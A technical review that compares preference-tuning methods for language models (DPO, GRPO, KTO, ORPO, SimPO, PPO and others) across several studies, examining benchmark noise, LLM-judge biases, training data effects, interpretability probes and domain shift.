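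It is also unclear how the scores in the table above were measured. The paper describes its held-out MATH test as 100 problems on which the model must assign a higher probability to a correct solution than to an incorrect one, but it does not specify whether the scores come from this test. If they do, guessing would score 50%, GRPO and RFT learned nothing measurable, and DPO had a built-in advantage because it trains on this comparison. However, the same methods scored zero on AIME, which fits a test of generated answers better. If the test had 100 problems, the gap between DPO and GRPO is far too large to be chance, but DPO's 6-point lead over SFT could be. The table's only information on variation between seeds is DPO's range at 100 problems.

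In another experiment, which bears more directly on a ceiling, Xu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers to general prompts, and measured how often the model preferred the better-rated answer. Seven preference methods scored between 43.4% and 55.2%. When they first trained the same model with SFT on chat data, all seven scored between 49.0% and 49.6%. They conclude that the strong fine-tuned model had saturated every method.

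This resembles a ceiling set by an earlier stage, but 49% is also about what coin flips would get. The best method without the extra SFT, the researchers' own TPO-S, scored 55.2%, and it fell to 49.2% with the extra SFT. If there is a ceiling at 49%, the added stage lowered it. It is just as likely that preference training had almost no effect after SFT, but the paper doesn't give the scores from before preference training that would be needed to check.

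Rankings also differ between the two studies. Xu and colleagues ran eight preference methods on three models, with five seeds each, and scored them on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. ORPO, the top variant in Li's test, came last on all three models, and SimPO, the worst in Li's test, came second or third. The size of the differences varied by model. Excluding ORPO, the gap between the best and worst methods was 1.7 points on Qwen3.5-9B and 6.2 points on Ministral-3-8B.

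### A sweep of 3,500 runs

Neither study tuned the settings of every method before comparing them. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, did so for 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They took 2-billion-parameter Gemma models already fine-tuned for the task and trained them either to summarise Reddit posts or to give helpful and harmless answers. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, including the learning rate. They then used a larger model to judge how often the best version's answers beat those of the starting checkpoint.

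With the 7B judge, win rates on summarisation ranged from 35% for deep Q-networks, an older reinforcement learning method, to 75% for GRPO. DPO had 69% and PPO 58%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO had 69%, GRPO 68% and PPO 59%. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so two algorithms near 70% must differ by about 9 points to be distinguishable. GRPO and DPO are therefore indistinguishable on both tasks, but the worst algorithms are clearly worse than the starting checkpoint. DPO in this study also collected new preferences during training, which removes one of the differences that favoured GRPO in Li's comparison.

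Tuning did not settle everything. For most algorithms the best learning rate was the lowest in the planned grid, so better settings may lie outside it. The judge is a further limit. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors are random, an algorithm that truly wins a share w of the comparisons will appear to win

$$0.7w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.4w$$

of them. Even an algorithm that always wins would then score only 70%, and a true difference of 10 points would look like 4. GRPO's 75% on summarisation is above this limit, either by chance or because the judge makes fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. On helpfulness and harmlessness, five algorithms scored between 66% and 69%, close to the most that such a judge could award. A more accurate judge might separate them without any change to the models.

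## Eight preference losses compared after equal tuning

Many papers have introduced a preference loss and claimed that it improves on DPO. An early example is KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *KTO* that it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning. They also warned that no single loss is best in every setting.

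In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the company T-Tech (2026) tested how much of such an advantage remains when every loss gets the same preparation and a similar search for good settings, whereas Li's sweep of 20 DPO variants had relied on default settings. They used about 651 GPU-days to compare eight losses. KTO was not among the eight, so the results are relevant to the kind of claim made for KTO but don't measure KTO itself.

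### One protocol for all eight

All eight losses train a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Six normally start from an SFT model. The other two, ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), start from a base model and combine imitation with ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the imitation into a separate SFT stage and kept only the ranking part of each loss.

For Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, adding a separate SFT stage was enough to raise ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. ASFT's rose from 14.5% to 16.4%. These win rates are measured against a fixed reference model and are length-controlled, which means that a statistical correction removes the LLM judge's bias toward long answers.

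The other change was to give ORPO and ASFT a β, which multiplies the scores inside the loss as it does in DPO. The original versions are equivalent to setting β = 1. On a summarisation task, tuning β added 7.0 points to ORPO's win rate and 43.4 points to ASFT's. Without this tuning, ASFT would have won about 44% of its comparisons instead of 87%, and a reader would probably have attributed the difference to a bad loss function.

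For each loss, the researchers then tried at least six values of β, in most cases with four learning rates. The tuning was not perfectly equal. With the 8B model, for example, they tried SimPO at only one learning rate, taken from earlier work. They also report the best AlpacaEval score each loss reached across its settings, so they used the same benchmark to choose the settings and to compare the losses. This probably inflates all the scores a little.

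### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Each loss gives an answer a score r based on its probability. DPO's score is log(π/π_ref), the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when training began. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), where π is instead the geometric average of the answer's token probabilities.

The losses also differ in how they combine the scores of the two answers. A *pairwise* loss depends only on the difference between them:

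$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}=-\log\sigma(\beta r_w-\beta r_l)$$

Here r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l that of the rejected one. With DPO's score, this is the DPO loss, and with log-odds it is the ranking part of ORPO. IPO and SimPO are pairwise too, although their formulas differ in other ways. A *pointwise* loss has a separate term for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{point}}=-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

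With log-odds, this is the ranking part of ASFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues class three other losses as pointwise: NCA (noise contrastive alignment), APO-Zero (a form of anchored preference optimisation) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO). But Cal-DPO is a hybrid, since its formula adds two pointwise terms to a pairwise one.

Suppose β is 1, the preferred answer scores 1 and the rejected answer scores −1. The pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 0.63. If both scores increase by 3, the difference between them is still 2, so the pairwise loss doesn't change. The pointwise loss rises to 2.15 because the rejected answer now has a positive score. Pointwise training therefore pushes the scores back down even though the answers are already in the right order.

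### Results by task and model size

The table gives percentages. The summarisation column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary of a Reddit post to a reference summary. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT on the large UltraChat conversation dataset and preference training on UltraFeedback. The mathematics columns give the average score on six benchmarks where a program checks the answers. The summarisation and chat models are from the Llama 3 family, and the mathematics models are Qwen 2.5.

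| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
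| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

In every column, the gap between SFT and the worst preference loss is larger than the gap between the worst loss and the best. On chat at 8B, for example, the win rate rises from 10.3% after SFT to 20.8% with the worst loss, and the best loss scores 7.5 points higher than that. New data in the preference stage cannot explain all of this rise, because in the experiment that used UltraFeedback for both stages, a model that only imitated the preferred answers won 6.7% of comparisons, while DPO won 23.4%. So the SFT model still had a lot of room to improve on this benchmark.

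By contrast, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in 2024 that preference training gave virtually no gain over SFT on older models of up to 7 billion parameters. They expected larger gains with stronger base models, and when the SFT data was less similar to the preference data.

On summarisation, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of the comparisons, and ASFT won slightly fewer. With 500 posts, two models near 91% must differ by about 3.5 points to be distinguishable, so these results don't support a ranking of the top seven. The test is also close to saturated. On chat at 3B, all eight losses fall within 1.1 points of each other, with standard errors of about half a point.

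A gap appears on chat at 8B, where the pairwise losses average 27.7% and the pointwise losses 22.6%. Even the lowest-scoring pairwise loss is 3.6 points ahead of the best pointwise one. The two groups separate in the same way on Arena-Hard, with averages of 20.1% and 15.3%, and on MT-Bench, where a different model, Kimi K2.5, was the judge.

With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. But the pairwise losses also differed from each other. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 22.3% and IPO 15.9%, a gap twice as large as IPO's lead over the pointwise Cal-DPO, which scored 12.7%.

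### How strong the pairwise advantage is

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the grouping with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four. If the true split produces a larger difference in averages than the other 69, the *p*-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest possible in this test. At 8B, all four chat measures reach this minimum.

The four confirmations are not independent, because all the scores come from the same trained models and two of the measures are versions of AlpacaEval. The researchers also ran eight tests, one for each of four measures at two model sizes. A Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.006, but the smallest a test with 70 groupings can produce is about 0.014. Two of the four measures also reach 0.014 at 3B, which means the pairwise losses took the top four places on those measures. They may therefore still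 have a small advantage at 3B.

Some of the 8B gap could still come from tuning. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so better settings for either group may lie outside the grid. A single lucky run is unlikely to have produced the gap. When the researchers averaged each loss's three best configurations, the pairwise losses scored between 25.7% and 27.1% and the pointwise ones between 20.3% and 22.8%. ORPO, which ranked first by best run, had the lowest average of the pairwise losses.

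The mathematics results don't depend on an LLM judge. At 7B, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlap. At 14B, the pairwise losses lead by 1.5 points on average, but not on every benchmark. On GSM8K, the pointwise Cal-DPO scored highest at 87.6%, compared with 87.3% for DPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, keeping the score fixed and changing only how the loss combined the two answers. They used two further scores from recent work, AlphaPO and a forward-KL version of DPO. The pairwise version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7B and by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14B.

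The same experiment weakens their broader claim that the type of loss matters more than the choice of score. At 14B, the pairwise forward-KL loss averaged 28.4% and DPO 32.8%. Both losses are pairwise and differ only in their score, yet the gap between them is about three times the average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. The claim fits the scores in DPO and ORPO, but not every possible score.

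SimPO finished far behind DPO in Li's experiments, but the gap was smaller after Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods. Their search chose a required lead of 0.8 in average log-probability per token at 7B and 0.05 at 14B, compared with 5 in Li's settings. SimPO then trailed DPO on GSM8K by 4.0 points at 7B and 1.5 at 14B. The two studies used different models and data, so this is not a direct test of Li's settings. SimPO's best β was also the largest value tried, so a larger one might improve its results further.

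In one result, an earlier training stage does seem to have limited what the losses could achieve. The 7B base model answered AIME 2024 problems correctly in 2.9% of attempts. After SFT this fell to 0.8%, and none of the eight losses raised it above 1.3%. This is weak evidence because there are only 30 problems, and at 14B most of the losses reversed the drop from SFT.

### Why a gap might appear only at intermediate difficulty

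Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard the task is for the model. In preference data, some prompts get higher scores than others, whichever answer a person prefers. A pointwise loss pushes every preferred answer's score up and every rejected answer's score down, so training has to remove these differences between prompts. A pairwise loss is unaffected by them, because a shift shared by both answers cancels out. On their account, removing the differences takes up capacity that the model could otherwise use to rank difficult pairs.

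A large model on an easy task has enough capacity both to remove the shifts and to learn the ranking, so the two kinds of loss perform equally. A small model on a hard task has too little capacity even to remove the shifts, so they again perform equally. Between these extremes, pointwise training uses capacity to remove the shifts and learns the ranking less well as a result.

They tested this with a toy network that had one hidden layer and learned to rank pairs of numbers. For about half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to the values of both answers. They trained networks with one to eight hidden units, 1,000 times per setting. Without the added constant, all the losses were equally accurate. With it, the losses were hard to distinguish at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate at three, and the difference disappeared above four.

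The toy model shows that the mechanism can work, but the evidence from language models is weaker. At 8B, scores varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the account predicts, but the results at 3B were mixed. The researchers also classified tasks as easy, intermediate or hard after seeing the results, and had no separate measure of difficulty.

Saturation is a simpler explanation for the equal scores on summarisation, but the chat results at 3B are harder to explain away. There, the pointwise losses achieved 92% of the pairwise losses' average gain over SFT, compared with only 71% at 8B. The pairwise advantage therefore grew with model size even as a share of the gain, so the smaller gap at 3B is not just a result of low scores leaving less room for one.

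### Varying the data instead of the loss

If a well-tuned loss makes only a modest difference, the amount or content of the training data may matter more. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data, training Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat before applying each loss. With 5–10% of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data scores on AlpacaEval.

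SFT data beyond that point hardly raised the final score, so a shortage of SFT examples did not limit these models. Smaller amounts did affect the ranking. With 3% of the data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, which both score well above it with the full set. However, the researchers had tuned each loss on the full-data checkpoint, and retuning for the smaller sets might have changed those results.

The content of the preference pairs made a larger difference. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets on 14 benchmarks, keeping DPO and its training settings fixed. The results below are percentages for a Llama 3.1 8B model. TuluDPO and the ORPO mix, a dataset named after the ORPO loss, are general-purpose collections. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback focus on helpfulness. HumanEval tests code.

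| Preference data | Average of 14 | MMLU | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 62.3 | 72.5 | 12.1 | 57.9 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 63.5 | 80.4 | 22.7 | 67.2 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 20.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 18.8 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 62.0 | 73.9 | 14.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 15.1 | 70.7 |
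| UltraMix | 56.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 | 23.6 | 69.1 |

Starting from the same checkpoint, DPO raised the average score by 3.9 points with TuluDPO as training data and by 0.1 with Code-Preference-Pairs. The gains mostly matched the content of the data. The code dataset gave the best HumanEval score of the five datasets but lowered the score on instruction following (IFEval). General knowledge scores changed least. After a Qwen 2.5 model was trained on each of the five datasets, its MMLU scores were within a point of one another.

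Djuhera and colleagues then used a reward model to check the pairs. In four of the five datasets, it scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. They built UltraMix from the five datasets by filtering out such pairs and selecting from the rest by quality and topic. UltraMix has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO and gave the highest average score for each of the eight models they tested.

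UltraMix's lead of about 2 points over TuluDPO probably overstates its quality, because the researchers revised the mixture in response to the benchmarks. The first version fell short on code and instruction following, so they added more pairs of both kinds and tested again. The five original datasets also differ in size (TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and UltraFeedback about 61,000), so the comparison can't separate the effect of content from the effect of size.

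These experiments also don't prove that data matter more than the loss, since neither group varied both at once. On GSM8K, scores varied by 5.6 points across the five datasets with Llama and by a similar 4.1 points across the eight losses with Qwen 7B. The dataset results do show that a model that has stopped improving on one set of preference pairs can still gain several points from another, with no change to the loss or the earlier stages.

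### The SFT stage and the choice of method

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared four methods on 13 benchmarks: DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimisation, a relative of DPO with no reference model. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with and without an SFT stage on UltraChat. With SFT, the four methods scored between 59.1% and 59.9% on MMLU, slightly below the SFT model's 60.9%. Without SFT, they scored between 62.3% and 63.1%.

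MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so two models must differ by around 1.1 points to be distinguishable. The methods within either group differ by less than that. But leaving out the SFT stage raised every method's score by 2.6 to 3.5 points. This fits the idea that earlier stages influence general knowledge scores more than the choice of method does. Since SFT lowered the scores here, it did not merely bring out what the model had learned in pretraining.

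When Saeidi and colleagues skipped SFT, DPO and IPO did worse than the SFT model on MT-Bench, whereas KTO and the contrastive method did about as well as with SFT. With SFT, all four methods scored best on MT-Bench when trained on only 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 preference pairs.

They concluded that KTO was the best method overall. Their tests of an instruction-tuned Mistral model show how a method can lead mainly because another lowers the score. On GSM8K, KTO scored 38.3% and DPO 33.6%, a gap of 4.7 points that is larger than noise between two single models would explain. But the comparison model, which received further SFT instead of preference training, scored 37.7%, so KTO's lead came mostly from a decline under DPO. On TruthfulQA, however, all four methods scored between 64% and 68%, compared with 49% for the SFT model.

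### A new best by half a point

Claims of better losses have continued. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proposed constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss. Their argument starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. If Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the optimal model satisfies

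$$\Delta^{*}=\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r_w-r_l}{\beta}$$

where r_w and r_l are now the true rewards of the two answers. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, Δ_ref is very negative, and the reward term may be too small to make Δ* positive. The optimal model then still favours the answer that people rejected. Yang and colleagues found this for 45.5% of the pairs in their data. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases, and that DPO's updates weaken before the model reaches the right order. CPO's margin keeps the updates strong for longer.

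The claimed difference in objectives is debatable. If people choose the preferred answer with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r_w − r_l), and the data contain both choices in those proportions, the average DPO loss is lowest when β(Δ − Δ_ref) = r_w − r_l. This is the RLHF solution, whatever the sign of Δ*. The two methods diverge when the data contain only one choice per pair, because DPO can then always lower its loss by increasing Δ, whether or not the reference model ranked the pair correctly.

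On Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO had the best scores in the comparison, but none of its leads is clearly larger than noise. On AlpacaEval 2, it led DPO by 0.55 points in raw win rate and SimPO by 0.66 in length-controlled win rate. On Arena-Hard, it led SimPO by 2.6 points, and each score has a 90% interval of roughly 2 points either way.

The choice of settings and judge had much larger effects. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues varied γ, the strength of CPO's margin, and the length-controlled win rate ranged from 26.3% to 34.0%. At γ = 0.25, the value in the main comparison, CPO scored 26.6% with the original GPT-4 judge and 34.0% with GPT-4.1. The baselines are also hard to reconcile with the results after equal tuning. ORPO scored 17.3% in the main comparison, close to KTO's 17.4% and nearly 8 points below DPO, but it was slightly ahead of DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiment.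 The different starting checkpoints and preference data could explain this, but so could insufficient tuning of ORPO.

CPO's advantage was much clearer when training started from a deliberately damaged checkpoint. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 15% to 17%, and CPO's were 24% to 28%. The choice of loss changed the win rate by 8 to 12 points, so the damaged checkpoint had not imposed the same limit on both methods.

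## Six methods with similar chat scores and different internal effects

Two methods can produce the same benchmark score and still change a model in different ways. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, looked for such differences in three small models: SmolLM3-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. They trained an instruction-following version of each on UltraFeedback with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO, using LoRA.

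They then tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, such as coding and roleplay. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers out of ten. On Qwen, five of the six methods averaged between 7.28 and 7.39, and the starting checkpoint scored 7.35. The sixth method, ORPO, fell to 5.41. On Llama, ORPO fell further, from 6.33 to 2.12.

The paper doesn't report how much the grades vary from question to question. If their standard deviation is 2.5 points, a plausible figure on a ten-point scale, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of 0.28. Two models scored independently must then differ by about 0.8 points for the gap to stand out from noise. Only ORPO's two drops are that large. Sinha and colleagues write that Llama benefits from DPO and SimPO, but the gains were 0.12 and 0.29, both below that threshold. Each category has only ten questions, which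 raises the threshold to about 2.2 points, so the category scores can't be used to rank the methods either.

ORPO's drops are real, but they may come from its learning rate, which was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, rather than from its loss function. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately, ORPO did about as well as DPO.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from a weighted sum of these numbers. Sinha and colleagues ran each model on preferred and rejected answers, then trained a probe to identify the preferred answer from the difference between the two sets of activations. The table shows the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer, in percent, next to the MT-Bench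 averages.

| Method | SmolLM chat | SmolLM probe | Llama chat | Llama probe | Qwen chat | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 4.84 | 76.6 | 6.33 | 84.4 | 7.35 | 89.0 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 92.2 | 6.31 | 95.8 | 7.28 | 97.0 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 81.8 | 6.36 | 94.6 | 7.35 | 94.8 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 76.6 | 6.23 | 84.7 | 7.37 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 76.6 | 6.62 | 84.6 | 7.33 | 89.1 |
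| DPO | 4.70 | 76.7 | 6.45 | 80.3 | 7.39 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 76.9 | 2.12 | 78.6 | 5.41 | 85.4 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read from the activations of all three models, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen. PPO and SimPO barely changed how accurately preferences could be read.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Sinha and colleagues picked the feature that was most active on average in each starting checkpoint and measured it again after training. ORPO weakened the feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. After KTO, the feature's typical strength was about the same, but its strength varied more from text to text.

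A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models at once, so researchers can compare the same feature before and after training. Most features survived every method. Sinha and colleagues report that KTO kept the existing features and added useful new ones, DPO changed the direction of many shared features, and ORPO weakened them. PPO and SimPO again resembled each other.

### How much the internal differences show

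Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how these models behave. On Qwen, the probe was slightly more accurate after ORPO than after DPO, yet ORPO's chat score was almost 2 points lower. KTO raised probe accuracy by 8 to 16 points without a detectable change in chat scores. A probe detects information in the activations, but the model may not use that information when it writes an answer. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the answers change, and Sinha and colleagues note that they ran no such causal tests.

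PPO and SimPO training may hardly have changed these models, which would explain their results more simply than a shared internal mechanism. If so, their unchanged chat scores are not evidence of a ceiling, because a method can't reach a limit without changing the model.

The methods also trained on different versions of UltraFeedback, and each probe used its method's version. PPO and GRPO shared one version, and SimPO and DPO shared another, so the data version can't explain differences between methods that shared one. PPO and SimPO both match the starting checkpoint's accuracy to within 0.3 points, which suggests that their two versions are about equally hard to classify. KTO used a third version, which splits the answer pairs into single labelled answers, and this could explain part of its lead.

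Some of Sinha and colleagues' explanations for their results don't fit the experiment. They attribute KTO's effect to a setting that penalises bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones, but they gave both equal weight. They also group SimPO with methods that train a model on its own answers over repeated rounds, although SimPO learns from fixed pairs, as DPO does.

The evidence from the dictionaries is weaker than the probe results. The sparse autoencoder's stated dictionary size is 4,096 features, but the feature measured in Llama is number 15,132, so at least one of these figures is wrong. In the crosscoders, about 95% of the features were never active by the end of training. Of the remaining features, most models counted one as new if it was even slightly stronger in the trained model than in the starting checkpoint, but for ORPO on Llama it had to be more than three times as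 strong. This difference alone would make ORPO appear to share more features with the starting checkpoint.

The probes still show that GRPO and PPO produced clearly different activations, even though they trained on the same version of the data and their chat scores were too close to tell apart. Finding out whether this difference affects behaviour would take a more sensitive test than an average of 80 grades from an LLM judge.

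### What LLM judges reward

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied what such judges respond to. They used Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions and compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They asked each judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average correlation between models' overall scores and their scores on each criterion was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and only 0.11 for conciseness.

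These correlations don't prove that style determines the verdict, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may give it a higher style score as a result. Feuer and colleagues therefore also altered their best-scoring model's answers and had a judge score them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
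| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge lowered its scores far more for a rude tone than for a false statement, and it also lowered them severely for brevity. However, the sarcasm affected the whole answer, while the factual error affected only one point in it. The judge was GPT-4o mini from July 2024, and newer judges may catch more errors. But many papers on preference losses used judges of that generation, and a loss that trains a model to write long, polite answers would have scored well in them.

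Feuer and colleagues also compared how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models. Arena-Hard's rankings correlated at 0.81 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have answer keys. With eight models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the disagreement between the two kinds of test could be small or large. In their broader comparison on 19 tests with answer keys, the best predictors of a model's results were the amount of SFT data and the variety of its prompts.

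### Five measures instead of one

Methods might differ on several qualities and still get similar chat scores if the score averages those qualities together. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured five qualities separately. They started from LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, after SFT on general instructions, and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO on a mixture of general and safety preferences.

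For most of the measures, Llama 3.1 70B judged each answer against a reference answer. *Factuality* is the share of answers at least as factual as the reference, and *conciseness* is the share at least as concise. *Safety* combines how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and a general rating of harmlessness. *Proactivity* measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request also explains the danger or suggests an alternative. *Diversity* measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

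The table gives percentages, except for diversity, which is an index. "Familiar" prompts resemble the training data. AlpacaEval contains new general prompts, while BeaverTails and DataAdvisor contain new harmful ones.

| Measure | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, familiar | 74.0 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
| Factuality, AlpacaEval | 60.5 | 58.9 | 66.2 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
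| Conciseness, familiar | 61.2 | 62.1 | 43.1 | 40.1 | 61.9 |
| Conciseness, AlpacaEval | 48.7 | 56.1 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| Diversity, familiar | 46.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| Harmful requests answered, familiar | 19.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Harmful requests answered, BeaverTails | 58.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 28.6 | 41.6 |
| Harmful requests answered, DataAdvisor | 91.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 34.3 | 45.8 |
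| Proactivity, familiar | 53.9 | 67.2 | 94.0 | 86.3 | 72.8 |
| Proactivity, DataAdvisor | 0.5 | 32.8 | 74.7 | 23.5 | 19.2 |

On factuality with familiar prompts, the four methods are within 3.2 points of each other, less than the 3.6 needed to tell two of them apart on 1,033 prompts. On the harmful requests in DataAdvisor, they range from 2% to 46%. No method refused more than about 5% of the harmless prompts, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything. On AlpacaEval prompts, DPO and KTO scored 7 to 8 points higher than PPO on factuality, but their answers were much less concise. The September 2025 preprint concluded that DPO and KTO excel in factual accuracy in general, but the published version limits this claim to prompts unlike the training data.

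The safety results are also relevant to the idea of a ceiling. Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the SFT model and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest. The model still answered 74% of the DataAdvisor requests this way, compared with 2% after PPO training. PPO therefore did more than select from answers that its starting checkpoint readily gave. The SFT stage had included no safety data, which left plenty of room for improvement.

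The ranking of the methods changed with a second model. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2, without PPO, DPO answered 42% of the DataAdvisor requests, up from 2% with the first model. KTO replaced DPO as the safest method, answering 16%, and ORPO again did worst of the three at 60%. Each method had one main group of settings, so the change may reflect how well those settings suited each model.

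The judge agreed with human raters on 98% of verdicts about safety, 85% about proactivity, 78% about factuality and 63% about conciseness. The raters chose between only two labels, so coin flips would agree about half the time. Two other LLM judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, gave the same conciseness verdict on only 35% of one set of answers. Llama 3.1 70B had also drafted the reference answers for the new harmful prompts. People reviewed and corrected these answers, but they may still have favoured models that refuse in a similar style.

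The paper also reports PPO's conciseness inconsistently. The table above uses answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model favour its most probable words more strongly, the paper gives PPO's conciseness score on familiar prompts as 64% in one place and 31% in another. The lower figure would make PPO the least concise method instead of one of the most concise.

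### Which differences persist in a new domain

Janiak and colleagues' results suggest that gaps between methods can widen on unfamiliar prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this more directly by collecting preferences in one domain and measuring performance in another. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. In the main experiment, the models learned to summarise informal Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Performance was measured by how often GPT-5 nano judged a model's summary better than a human-written reference.

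The table gives win rates for Llama in percent. In the last column, the SFT stage also included news articles with their summaries, but the preferences still came only from Reddit.

| Method | Reddit, trained on Reddit | News, trained on Reddit | News, SFT on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 68.5 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 57.0 |
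| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 60.7 |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two domains, which was 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO. They conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain and that GRPO does not. But DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit, where it led GRPO by 27 points. On news, DPO lost that lead but did about as well as GRPO and PPO, with all three within 1.6 points of one another.

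KTO led ORPO by 20 points on Reddit and 16 on news, but this lead disappeared once the SFT stage included news. Every method except DPO then scored between 55% and 61%, close to the 57% of SFT alone. DPO still led the next best method by about 8 points. A shortage of news examples in the SFT stage had therefore caused much of the earlier spread between methods.

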